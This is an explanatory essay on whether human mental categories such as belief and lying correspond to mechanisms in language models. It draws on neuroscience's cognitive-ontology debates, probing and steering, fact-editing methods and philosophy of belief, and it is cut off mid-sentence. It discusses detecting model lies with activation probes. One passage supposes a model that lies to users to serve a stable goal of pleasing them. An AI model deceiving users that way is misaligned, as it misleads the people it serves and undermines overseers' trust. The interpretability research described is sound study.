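# Do human categories of mind match the mechanisms of language models?

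## What it means for a category to match a mechanism

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people describe them with words made for human minds, saying that a model believes, wants, reasons, flatters or gets angry. Philosophers use the term folk psychology for the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. It is an open question whether these words refer to anything specific inside the programs. Researchers can partly answer it by inspecting and altering the numbers that a model computes.

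Suppose a model states that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A person who said this in earnest would be either lying or mistaken, and the difference affects what they do next. A liar knows the right answer, will use it when it helps, and may invent a cover story under questioning. Someone who is mistaken doesn't know the right answer and will accept the correction on seeing a map. The model may or may not contain a comparable difference. In some cases it might compute "Canberra" at an intermediate stage and replace it in later processing, while in others "Canberra" never appears at all. Alternatively, a single process of producing plausible text might lie behind both cases, and the word "lie" would describe only what the prompt asked for.

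### Joints and kinds

In Harold Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing things into classes "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would. A class that follows the joints is now called a natural kind. It reflects real structure in the world, so learning about some members helps us predict what the others are like. If we find out that one dog can catch rabies, for example, we learn something about dogs in general. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on natural kinds contrasts "dog" and "water" with the class of round green things. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls belong to that class, but we can't infer anything else about them from their membership.

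Philosophers disagree about what holds a kind together. For Richard Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism keeps in balance, though no member needs to have all of them. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Ontology*, drops the requirement of a mechanism. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", so a property or set of properties counts as a kind when it has systematic causal links to other properties. He argues that in many cases nothing that holds the cluster together can properly be called a mechanism, and that independent causes may produce the same cluster repeatedly. He also thinks the word "natural" is misleading, since scientists study synthetic chemicals and artificially intelligent systems, which are just as real even though humans made them.

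Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts set different standards for finding lying in a model. On Boyd's stricter version, some internal mechanism would have to produce the whole cluster of properties: the false statement, the withheld correct answer, the sensitivity to what the listener already knows, and the cover story. On Khalidi's version, these properties would only have to reliably cause and predict one another, even if different mechanisms produced them in different conversations. Researchers who look for a single internal signature of lying are applying something close to Boyd's standard. If they don't find one, lying in the model might still meet Khalidi's.

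A human category can also fail in part. Sometimes it has to be split into narrower categories. The encyclopedia entry reports a proposal that "memory" is not a natural kind, although memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. It reports a similar proposal that "emotion" is not a natural kind, although "fear" may be. Two categories can also merge if they turn out to cover the same thing. This would happen if a model's lies and its mistakes came about in the same way and had the same further consequences.

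Pluralists add that there may be several correct ways to divide things into categories. The essay *Plato's joints* examines the skeleton from the standpoints of a butcher and a biologist, and concludes that even an animal's body has no single natural division into parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* discusses one form of pluralism, "promiscuous realism", using psychiatric categories as its example. Pluralism still requires a category to support predictions, which rules out the class of round green things. A pluralist about language models would likewise have to explain what "lying" predicts that "false statement" does not.

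### The precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have already had a version of this dispute. A cognitive ontology is the list of mental states and processes that a theory of mind takes to exist. Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Ontology*, traces the current argument about such lists largely to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston. Price and Friston pointed out that tasks any traditional theory would treat as different, such as naming pictures, discriminating braille and deciding whether words rhyme, activate the same brain regions. Conversely, what should be a single process can activate very different regions on different occasions.

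The left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, a patch of cortex, illustrates the difficulty. It is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards, and in 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded that its function was to identify the visual forms of words. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* discusses Price and Friston's list of other tasks that activate it: naming colour patches, deciding how an object is used (compared with deciding how big it is), and reading braille by touch. Activity there is therefore poor evidence that someone is reading.

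Neuroscientists call the step from brain activity back to a mental process reverse inference, and Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, write it out with Bayes' rule, where M is the mental process and A the activation:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

Suppose a brain region is active in 90% of memory tasks and 60% of all tasks, and one task in five involves memory. Seeing the region active raises the probability that the task involves memory from 20% to 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 30%. The increase is small because the region is also active in many tasks that don't involve memory. A region that responds to nearly everything provides little evidence of any one process, even if it reliably responds to that process.

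Price and Friston's remedy was to describe regions more abstractly. If the fusiform region performs "sensorimotor integration", then it does the same thing in reading and in braille. Klein objects that almost the whole cortex integrates sensation and movement, so the label is compatible with any theory of reading. He compares such a region to the pistons in a diesel truck with an engine brake, which sometimes drive the truck and sometimes slow it. A description general enough to cover both jobs would also apply to every other part of the engine. He would rather define a region's function relative to the network it is working in at the time. A report that some part of a language model "has to do with truth" may be too general in the same way.

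Russell Poldrack and his collaborators argued for a more thorough revision, in which scientists would rebuild the list of mental processes from brain data. In one study, he and two colleagues trained a classifier on the brain activity of people doing eight different tasks. It could then identify which task a new person was doing from their brain activity, with over 80% accuracy. In another study, which Klein recounts, Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues collected published brain maps for four supposed components of cognitive control: response selection, response inhibition, task switching and working memory. A classifier could tell most of them apart but was markedly worse at identifying task switching, which suggested that task switching might not belong on the list.

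Ellie Beam and colleagues at Stanford later applied the idea on a larger scale. They clustered more than 1,600 terms for mental functions by the brain circuits that appeared alongside them in over 18,000 papers. According to Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022), the six resulting domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Emotion was not a separate domain, and its usual components fell mostly under memory and reward. Beam chose the number six, though, to compare the result with an expert scheme of the same size, the Research Domain Criteria of the US National Institute of Mental Health.

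Quah, Jo and colleagues, in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, tested that expert scheme on 84 brain maps from 19 studies and 6,192 participants. They fitted competing groupings to 37 of the maps and checked them on the rest. A grouping derived from the data fitted the unseen maps better than the experts' grouping on most measures. It broke up the experts' "cognitive systems" and added one factor common to nearly all tasks. Maps from the experts' "sensorimotor systems" stayed together on a single factor, while maps from "cognitive systems" and from the domain for fear and threat were spread over several.

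Many philosophers and neuroscientists deny that psychological categories must neatly match mechanisms. Klein notes in an encyclopedia entry that the brain has no "tennis forehand area", because a forehand combines many basic operations, and even basic operations need not map simply onto brain tissue. Khalidi holds that a psychological category can be valid without coinciding with any neural structure. Eliminativists, at the opposite extreme, expect science to discard folk psychology altogether.

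Twenty years after Price and Friston's paper, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, judge that the field has not reached that paper's goal and has no agreed list. They argue that the problem is not only a shortage of data, because a researcher deciding whether two tasks engage the same mechanism also has to choose how abstractly to describe the mechanism and where to draw its boundary. For example, two kinds of retrieval might look identical in a scanner that measures blood flow but differ in their electrical rhythms. Whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on what the researcher set out to explain, so the psychological category still affects the answer.

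The critics seem to be right that failing to find a single region for a term is only weak evidence against the category. But if no internal difference, whether local or spread out, corresponds to the difference between lying and being mistaken, then that distinction does not describe the model's mechanism, though it may still have other uses.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

Researchers with access to a language model's internals can record its activity directly and change it precisely. This is rarely possible with a brain, because scans record neural activity only indirectly and experimenters have few ways to change it with precision.

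Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. One token at one layer may have several thousand of them, and they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text, or of the model's response, varies.

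A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. The simplest kind uses a difference in means. A researcher collects activations from lies and from truthful statements, averages each group, and subtracts:

d = mean(lies) − mean(truthful statements)

The probe then scores any new activation h by the dot product h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …, and a high score means "lie".

Suppose each token's activation has only two numbers. Two truthful statements have activations (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2), and two lies have activations (4, 5) and (4, 7), with mean (4, 6). The difference between the means is d = (3, 4). The truthful statements then score 7 and 15 and the lies 32 and 40, so a cut-off of 23.5, halfway between the two average scores, classifies all four correctly. Researchers often report such results as AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive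 example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and this probe gets the maximum of 1.

To compare two directions a and b, researchers use cosine similarity, which divides out their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Now add some honest mistakes to the example. If their mean is (5, 5), their difference from the truthful statements is (4, 3), and the cosine with the lying direction is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. An average mistake scores 35 on the lie probe, next to 36 for an average lie, so the probe detects falsehood and is blind to the difference between lies and mistakes. If the mistakes have mean (5, −1) instead, their direction is (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and an average mistake scores 11, exactly as much as an average truthful statement. (Intuitions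 from two dimensions need adjusting for real models. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is already a substantial overlap.)

In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model is running and watches how the output changes. Adding (3, 4) to the average truthful activation (1, 2) gives (4, 6), the average activation for lies, and the experimenter checks whether the model then produces falsehoods. In ablation, the experimenter removes or overwrites part of the activations, for instance their whole component along d, to see which abilities get worse.

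Either intervention can produce a dissociation, in which one ability or behaviour changes and another doesn't. Neuropsychologists have long relied on dissociations in patients with brain damage. Piai and colleagues cite single cases of people who could no longer recall events but could still retrieve words, and cases of the reverse. However, a dissociation that seems clean can become less clear with further testing. Piai and colleagues also describe three patients with hippocampal damage and profound amnesia who had no ordinary language deficit on standard tests, yet named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did.

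### Having the concept of lying, and lying

All these methods are open to a particular misreading when the subject is a language model. Language models learn from text about people. A model will predict the next line of a courtroom novel better if it tracks which character is lying, just as it will if it tracks whether the scene is set in Paris. So it would not be surprising to find a pattern in the activations that represents lying in the same sense that some pattern represents Paris.

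The lying pattern shows that the model represents the concept of lying, just as the Paris pattern shows that it represents Paris. It doesn't show whether the concept organises the model's own processing, meaning whether the model produces false statements differently when they are lies. A probe that reacts to the sentence "he deceived the jury" might not react when the model itself tells a user something false.

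Steering helps to separate these possibilities if the experimenter measures the right thing. Adding a Paris direction may make the model write about cafés and the Seine. If adding a lying direction only makes the model write about liars, it has also changed only the topic. The result is more informative if the model starts giving wrong answers to questions about unrelated subjects that it otherwise gets right.

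Even that result is ambiguous, because the model may answer falsely by continuing the text as a lying character would, using a concept it learned from novels and court reports. In that case the concept does organise the model's behaviour, at least in that setting, and there is little difference between representing lying and lying. Whether this happens is an empirical question that probably has to be settled separately for each category. One useful check is to train a probe on stories in which characters lie and test it on the model's own answers, then train another on the model's answers and test it on the stories.

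### Five tests

The record in neuroscience and the methods above suggest five tests for any claim that a human category matches something in a model.

*Can the category be read from activations?* If no probe can tell the model's lies from its truthful statements, there is little reason to think that lying matches a mechanism in the model, though a better probe might succeed later. A successful probe is only weak evidence of a match, because activations carry a lot of information about the text and the probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Poldrack and Yarkoni similarly warn that although frontal activity in the brain increases when people take longer to respond, this does not show that the activity causes the delay.

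*Does the reading carry over to new data?* A probe can pick up any difference between its two training sets, and the category may not be the only one. Suppose a model instructed to lie adds supporting detail, so that its two lies are 16 and 20 words long and its two truthful answers are 7 and 9. Suppose too that the first of the model's two activation numbers equals the sentence's word count and the second is always zero. The difference in means is (18, 0) − (8, 0) = (10, 0), and the probe separates the two sets perfectly, but only by length. On new statements of equal length its AUROC falls to 0.5. If every lie is shorter than every truthful answer, its AUROC falls to 0, because the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. Brain imaging has nearly the same problem, because a region that works for longer on a task gives a stronger signal whatever the task is.

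A probe trained on lies about geography might fail on lies about the model's own instructions because its training set has confounds, or because the two kinds of lie share no mechanism. In the second case, the human category of lying covers more than one mechanism in the model. Telling the two explanations apart usually takes several training sets that vary in length, topic and wording.

*Is it separate from neighbouring categories?* High accuracy is easy to get when there are few alternatives. Poldrack and Yarkoni observe that decoding whether someone is looking at a face or a house is much easier than decoding which of all possible objects it is. A probe given only lies and truths has a similarly easy task, so researchers need to test it on mistakes, fiction, sarcasm and guesses too. They can compare the directions for each category by cosine similarity, and can also run each probe on the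 other categories' data. The second comparison matters because two probes with perpendicular directions can still classify the examples the same way, if the properties they track always occur together in those examples.

One test of a match is whether intervening on the mechanism changes the matching behaviour and little else. Language models offer much better evidence on this than brain scans can. The "little else" condition matters most because pushing the activations hard enough in any direction will wreck a model's output and make some of its answers false. A careful experiment therefore compares the lying direction with random directions of the same length, and checks that grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge survive. The strongest result would be a pair of interventions, one that removes lies without affecting mistakes and another that does the reverse.

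*Does it appear when nobody supplies the labels?* In the other tests, people sort the examples beforehand, and a method that starts from the word "lie" may find some direction that matches it. Another approach is to let an algorithm group the activations and then interpret the groups. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that learn to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The studies by Beam and by Quah took a similar approach in neuroscience, and both show that such methods still rely on human categories. Beam's terms came from psychologists' vocabulary, and Quah's brain maps came from tasks that psychologists had designed. Discovery also depends on the sample. Quah and colleagues found the domain of arousal underrepresented in their material, so the lack of a clear factor for it would have been weak evidence about the brain. Similarly,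 if a model hardly ever lies in the text sampled, failing to find a feature for lying would be weak evidence about the model.

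## The argument over whether neural networks contain beliefs at all

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended the best-known version of eliminativism, eliminative materialism, in 1981. He treated folk psychology as a theory of what happens inside people's heads, and a poor one. Its propositional attitudes are states directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. Churchland proposed to eliminate them, as chemists had eliminated phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning released.

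Nine years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a particular kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. (Connectionism models thought with networks of simple connected units, the ancestors of today's language models.) They didn't argue that human memory does work that way, and they pointed out that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject network models of the mind. Language models are neural networks, so for them the only open question is whether they are networks of the relevant kind.

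### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, which they called Network A, to classify sixteen short sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have gills", and six were false, such as "cats have gills". They encoded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, which fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. Training adjusted the connection strengths, called weights, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

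The information that dogs have fur is hard to locate in Network A. The network has 64 connections from the inputs to the hidden units and four more to the output, and each contributes to the answers for many sentences. Older models of memory gave each proposition its own node in a diagram, so a modeller could delete "dogs have fur" by erasing that node.

Network B was then trained on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the extra belief. Training Network B separately, instead of teaching Network A one more sentence, weakens the comparison because some of the differences may come from the separate training run rather than the added sentence.

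Ramsey and colleagues also argue that people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural kind in folk psychology. Countless networks could encode the same information, but Ramsey and colleagues call these networks "a chaotically disjunctive set" because, described in terms of weights and units, they have nothing in common that would support a prediction.

### From scattered storage to no beliefs

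The argument depends on the claim that folk psychology requires propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs and other attitudes are functionally discrete, have interpretable content, and help cause other attitudes and behaviour. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The causal role is clearest when someone has two routes to the same conclusion. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from one belief, the other, or both.

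Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the reasoning in four steps. A fifth is needed to get from a false theory to the absence of beliefs:

1. The network has no separate part that represents any single proposition.
2. So no single stored proposition can be the cause of a particular output.
3. Folk psychology holds that single beliefs do cause particular inferences and actions.
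4. So if human memory works like this network, folk psychology is false.
5. It is false in so basic a way that beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues considered several objections to the claim about storage. One was that a network's weights might contain a hidden code similar to a word processor's. A word processor may scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, but an engineer who knew the system could still erase exactly that sentence. They conceded that they couldn't rule out such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that it was likely to exist.

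Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity across the hidden units while the network processes the sentence. The authors answered that this pattern lasts only as long as the processing, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough. But in Network A all the dispositions depend on the same weights, so it seems impossible for one to be idle while another is at work, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel can be.

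Egan thinks the argument is wrong to infer from scattered storage that beliefs cause nothing. Something can be spread out and still be a cause, and researchers who work with distributed representations generally treat them as causes. An item that is distinct in one science also need not be distinct in the science below it. Geneticists hold that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the gene's chemical structure may have no special role in the laws of biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be distinct at the level of psychology without being distinct at the level of weights. Egan cites a very simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation.

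This reply shows that the second step of the inference doesn't follow from the first. But it doesn't establish that any given network has separable beliefs at the higher level, which would require evidence that a belief acts as a unit.

Egan and others also deny that common sense requires the mind to have any particular architecture. On Egan's "minimalist" reading, folk psychology includes the claim that beliefs are internal states with content that cause behaviour, but no claim about how they are built. Children can attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether the underlying structures are discrete. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, poses a dilemma about propositional modularity. If it means only that something implements our beliefs, it may well be part of common sense, but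 no discovery about networks could refute it. If it means that the machinery itself comes in belief-sized, sentence-like pieces, a discovery could refute it, but it was never part of common sense. People say both that a woman saw the boat and that she saw that the boat was approaching, without concluding that she has separate visual systems for objects and facts.

The philosopher Martin Davies took the opposite view, arguing that to have the concept of a bachelor, a thinker must use the same internal state in every inference about bachelors. Distributed networks tend not to work like that. For example, their patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have only a family resemblance. Davies accepted that a being built this way would not have beliefs. Egan answers that common sense includes no view about how concepts work either.

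Daniel Dennett went further than Egan or Bogdan. He held that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, which an observer can use to predict what a system will do, and denied that they are inner causes. Someone playing against a chess program may correctly predict that it will move its queen by supposing that it wants to win and believes the queen is under attack. The prediction works however the program is written, even if the relevant information is scattered across it. Egan objects that this misdescribes ordinary explanation. When we say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was damaging her health, we seem to be naming a cause, just as we do when we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Egan also imagines a robot that Martians operate by remote control. Its behaviour fits the human pattern perfectly, but the beliefs behind it belong to the Martians.

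A false theory may still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling such cases from ones like phlogiston, where the thing itself turned out not to exist, and that the decision is a judgement call. William Lycan would keep the word "belief" for whatever information-bearing inner state psychology eventually finds, even if it has few of the properties we now expect. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same standard would let us say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

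The claim about what common sense requires seems to be the weakest part of the argument. But without that claim, folk psychology would make no prediction about mechanism, so inspecting a network could neither refute nor confirm it. Bogdan accepts both consequences. It is still worth knowing whether a model stores its facts separately.

### Changing one fact in a language model

Researchers can now change one fact in a trained model and check what else has changed, an experiment that the comparison of Networks A and B only approximated. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the goal as a change to the weights that encodes one new fact "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". This engineering goal is very close to functional discreteness.

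The usual method builds on work that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It begins with causal tracing, which Chalmers (2025) illustrates in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model outputs "Paris". The experimenter then runs it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, and it no longer outputs "Paris". On further runs, the experimenter keeps the corruption but restores the original activation at one place at a time, to see which places bring "Paris" back. Apart from the end of the network, where the answer has to appear anyway, restoring activations in certain middle layers has the most effect.

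Those layers contain feed-forward blocks, which process each token's list of numbers separately. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), such blocks often store facts as pairs of keys and values. The key is the activation at the last token of the subject, here "Tower", and the value is what the block produces in response. Write the block's weights as a matrix W, so that a key k produces the value Wk. To make a chosen key k\* produce a new value v\*, the simplest edit adds this to the weights:

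ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)

The output for any other key k then moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*)

Changing the value stored under k\* doesn't affect the value stored under k if the two keys are orthogonal. If the keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the value for k moves by 60% of the intended change. Meng's method, ROME, reduces this side effect by taking into account which keys the model already uses. So in this picture, facts are separate to the extent that their keys are orthogonal.

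The edits work, up to a point. Chalmers reports that after an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, a model will also advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome. A later method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts in one pass. But a successful edit shows where an experimenter can change the answer, which need not be where the model stored the fact. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, therefore goes too far when it credits Meng and colleagues with proving that models store facts in locally editable modules and not scattered across the whole network. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) better describes facts as stored in "a distributed but partially localizable form". It also notes that as edits accumulate, unrelated behaviour drifts and the model eventually loses what it had learned.

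Single edits have problems too. *ALOE* (2026) lists three documented failures: an edit disturbs other facts about the same subject, damages knowledge outside its intended scope, and fails to reach facts that the new one implies. The design of the key probably helps explain the first. A transformer brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tower" is the same whether the sentence goes on to ask where the tower is or what it is made of. An edit at that point affects the answers to both questions, so it isolates something more like a file on the Eiffel Tower than a single belief about it.

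Edits that fail to carry over to implied facts raise a separate problem. Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome will also conclude that it is in Italy. Egan doubts that people ever gain or lose exactly one belief, because beliefs are connected in this way. An edit that changes only one sentence is therefore too isolated to be a change of belief. Chalmers gives the example of an edited model that doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which is an example of the missing common state that worried Davies. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which edits that succeed on the original prompt do worse when tested with natural questions and free-form answers.

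*STEAM* (2025) asks whether an edited fact is "hard-coded for output prediction or integrated into the model's knowledge structure". The usual editing procedure gives some reason to suspect hard-coding, because it chooses the new value to make the desired words more probable, not to make the model's other answers consistent with them.

On this evidence, the storage premise as Ramsey and colleagues stated it is wrong for today's models. They thought it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a network's computation. Causal tracing makes that question meaningful and often gives a rough answer. But the answers are a matter of degree, and the units that editing isolates don't correspond well to single beliefs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept more than one way of dividing a network into parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability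 Needs Philosophy*, they argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the key-and-value picture is useful for changing a model's answer but much less useful for predicting what else the model will conclude after the change.

### What would count as finding a belief

Chalmers wants researchers to look for attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, inside AI systems, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would have to identify whole propositions as well as concepts, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also have to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one as its goal. If the programme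 succeeded, it would produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes with their contents. A simplified entry for a chess-playing system would record the goal of winning, a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Fact editing does not yet meet this standard, because it handles one prespecified fact at a time, while a log would have to pick up thoughts that nobody had anticipated. It also deals only with something like belief and has no obvious counterpart for goals. Chalmers expects that belief and desire may give way to "generalized" attitudes with more precise definitions. He defines these so broadly that a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. With these definitions, researchers can proceed without first settling whether a model has a mind. But a successful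 log could then show that the system has goals and representations without showing that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Interpretationism in its pure form holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that this view may grant beliefs to thermometers, which is one reason some philosophers add background conditions. Egan's example of a remote-controlled robot is another reason. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and causal role. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a 2011 estimate by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that this is probably the majority view of belief among philosophers of mind.

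In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply both standards to language models. They think the case for internal representation is strong. Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board.

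On both views, a representation of the board counts as a belief only if it also guides action in a stable way. Goldstein and Levinstein find much weaker evidence for this. Small changes to a prompt can change what a model says, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal with one picture of the world. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it lies to serve that goal.

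Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist to have the easier task, partly because it will be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is lying or has no settled view. Researchers have complete access to a model's internals, but far less behavioural evidence about it than they have about people. To answer the old worry about kangaroos, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's long-standing beliefs would be in its weights and its current thoughts in its activations. In the version of their paper published in July, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) still call the data on whether models have minds "inconclusive".

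### The deflationary arguments

Deflationists think it is always a mistake to attribute mentality to a language model, so in their view no experiment of this kind would find a belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two deflationist arguments.

One argument against attributing beliefs to language models starts from their failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we conclude that he doesn't understand arithmetic and look for another explanation of his good scores, such as memorised answers. Language models likewise often fail when someone slightly rewords a task they had seemed to master. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability best explains it. Earlier models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry",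 but they received the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. People also fail in patterned ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

This argument works well against isolated failures, but it is weaker when failures are widespread and depend on a question's wording rather than its content. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong counterevidence. They add that it is unclear how closely a model's successes and failures must resemble ours, since some features of human belief, such as our discomfort at contrary evidence, may not be essential to belief.

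The other argument is that a model's behaviour comes only from predicting the next token, or from multiplying matrices, so explaining it does not require beliefs. This works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. We can explain human behaviour by neurons and still explain it by beliefs, and predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. The mechanical explanation is simpler, but it is compatible with any output, so it does not predict which one the model will produce.

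A stricter version holds that models' words can't mean anything because the models have the wrong history. As Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021, their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might still learn to represent its readers' states of mind, particularly when people's preferences shape its training, and that nobody knows which histories a mind requires.

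They concede that when a model reports conscious experiences, the many such reports in its training text may completely explain the behaviour. They don't extend this point to beliefs, but it seems to apply there too, because the training text is also full of sentences beginning "I believe". If so, a model's statements about its own beliefs are poor evidence that it has any, and the case has to rest on other behaviour or on the model's internals.

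Under their own position, "modest inflationism", we can attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but should be more cautious about attributing consciousness. In the main example, that sense is representationalist, so having a belief or desire means having an internal state with the right content and causal powers. They argue that such attributions are legitimate and leave it to others to find the states.

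### One result, different verdicts

Two imaginary models show how much the answer depends on the view of belief one starts from. In the first, a small change to the weights switches the answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" from Paris to Rome and changes nothing else, so the model still recommends a flight to Paris to anyone who wants to climb the tower. In the second, every answer, plan and inference fits the belief that the tower is in Paris, but no change to the weights can alter that belief without altering hundreds of others.

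| View | Separable fact, inconsistent behaviour | Consistent behaviour, no separable fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and colleagues on folk psychology | A discrete state, but with too small a causal role | No belief |
| Pure interpretationism | No settled belief about where the tower is | A belief |
| Representationalism | A state with some of the right content, but the wrong role | A belief, if some spread-out state has the content and does the causal work |
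| Egan's minimalism | Probably no belief, because of the behaviour | A belief, if the model's own internal states cause the behaviour |
| Deflationism | No belief, and a typical failure of robustness | No belief, since training explains the behaviour |

The clean edit in the first model would matter a great deal to Ramsey and colleagues, who challenged their critics to find this kind of separable code. A pure interpretationist would consider the edit irrelevant and count only the flight recommendation. If a search for a separable fact failed in the second model, Ramsey and colleagues would consider the failure decisive, but it would not interest Egan.

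Real models fall somewhere between the two. Experiments that only locate a fact in a model, or only test whether its answers agree, don't bear on some of these views. An experiment that changes an internal state and then checks a wide range of answers and choices would bear on nearly all of them, although a deflationist who argues from the model's origins could still deny that it has beliefs.

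## Belief: whether one state lies behind what a model says and chooses

Researchers have to decide what counts as a belief before they look for one inside a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation meets each condition, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. They leave open whether any model has such a representation.

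They recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by letting them choose one and offering them a dollar if it happens. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

### Four conditions

Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode from a model be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that gave "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" the same score could not help explain this. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief, because researchers have to use settled facts as their true test sentences, and a probe may only have learned to detect sentences that are easy to verify online or that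 most people in the West accept.

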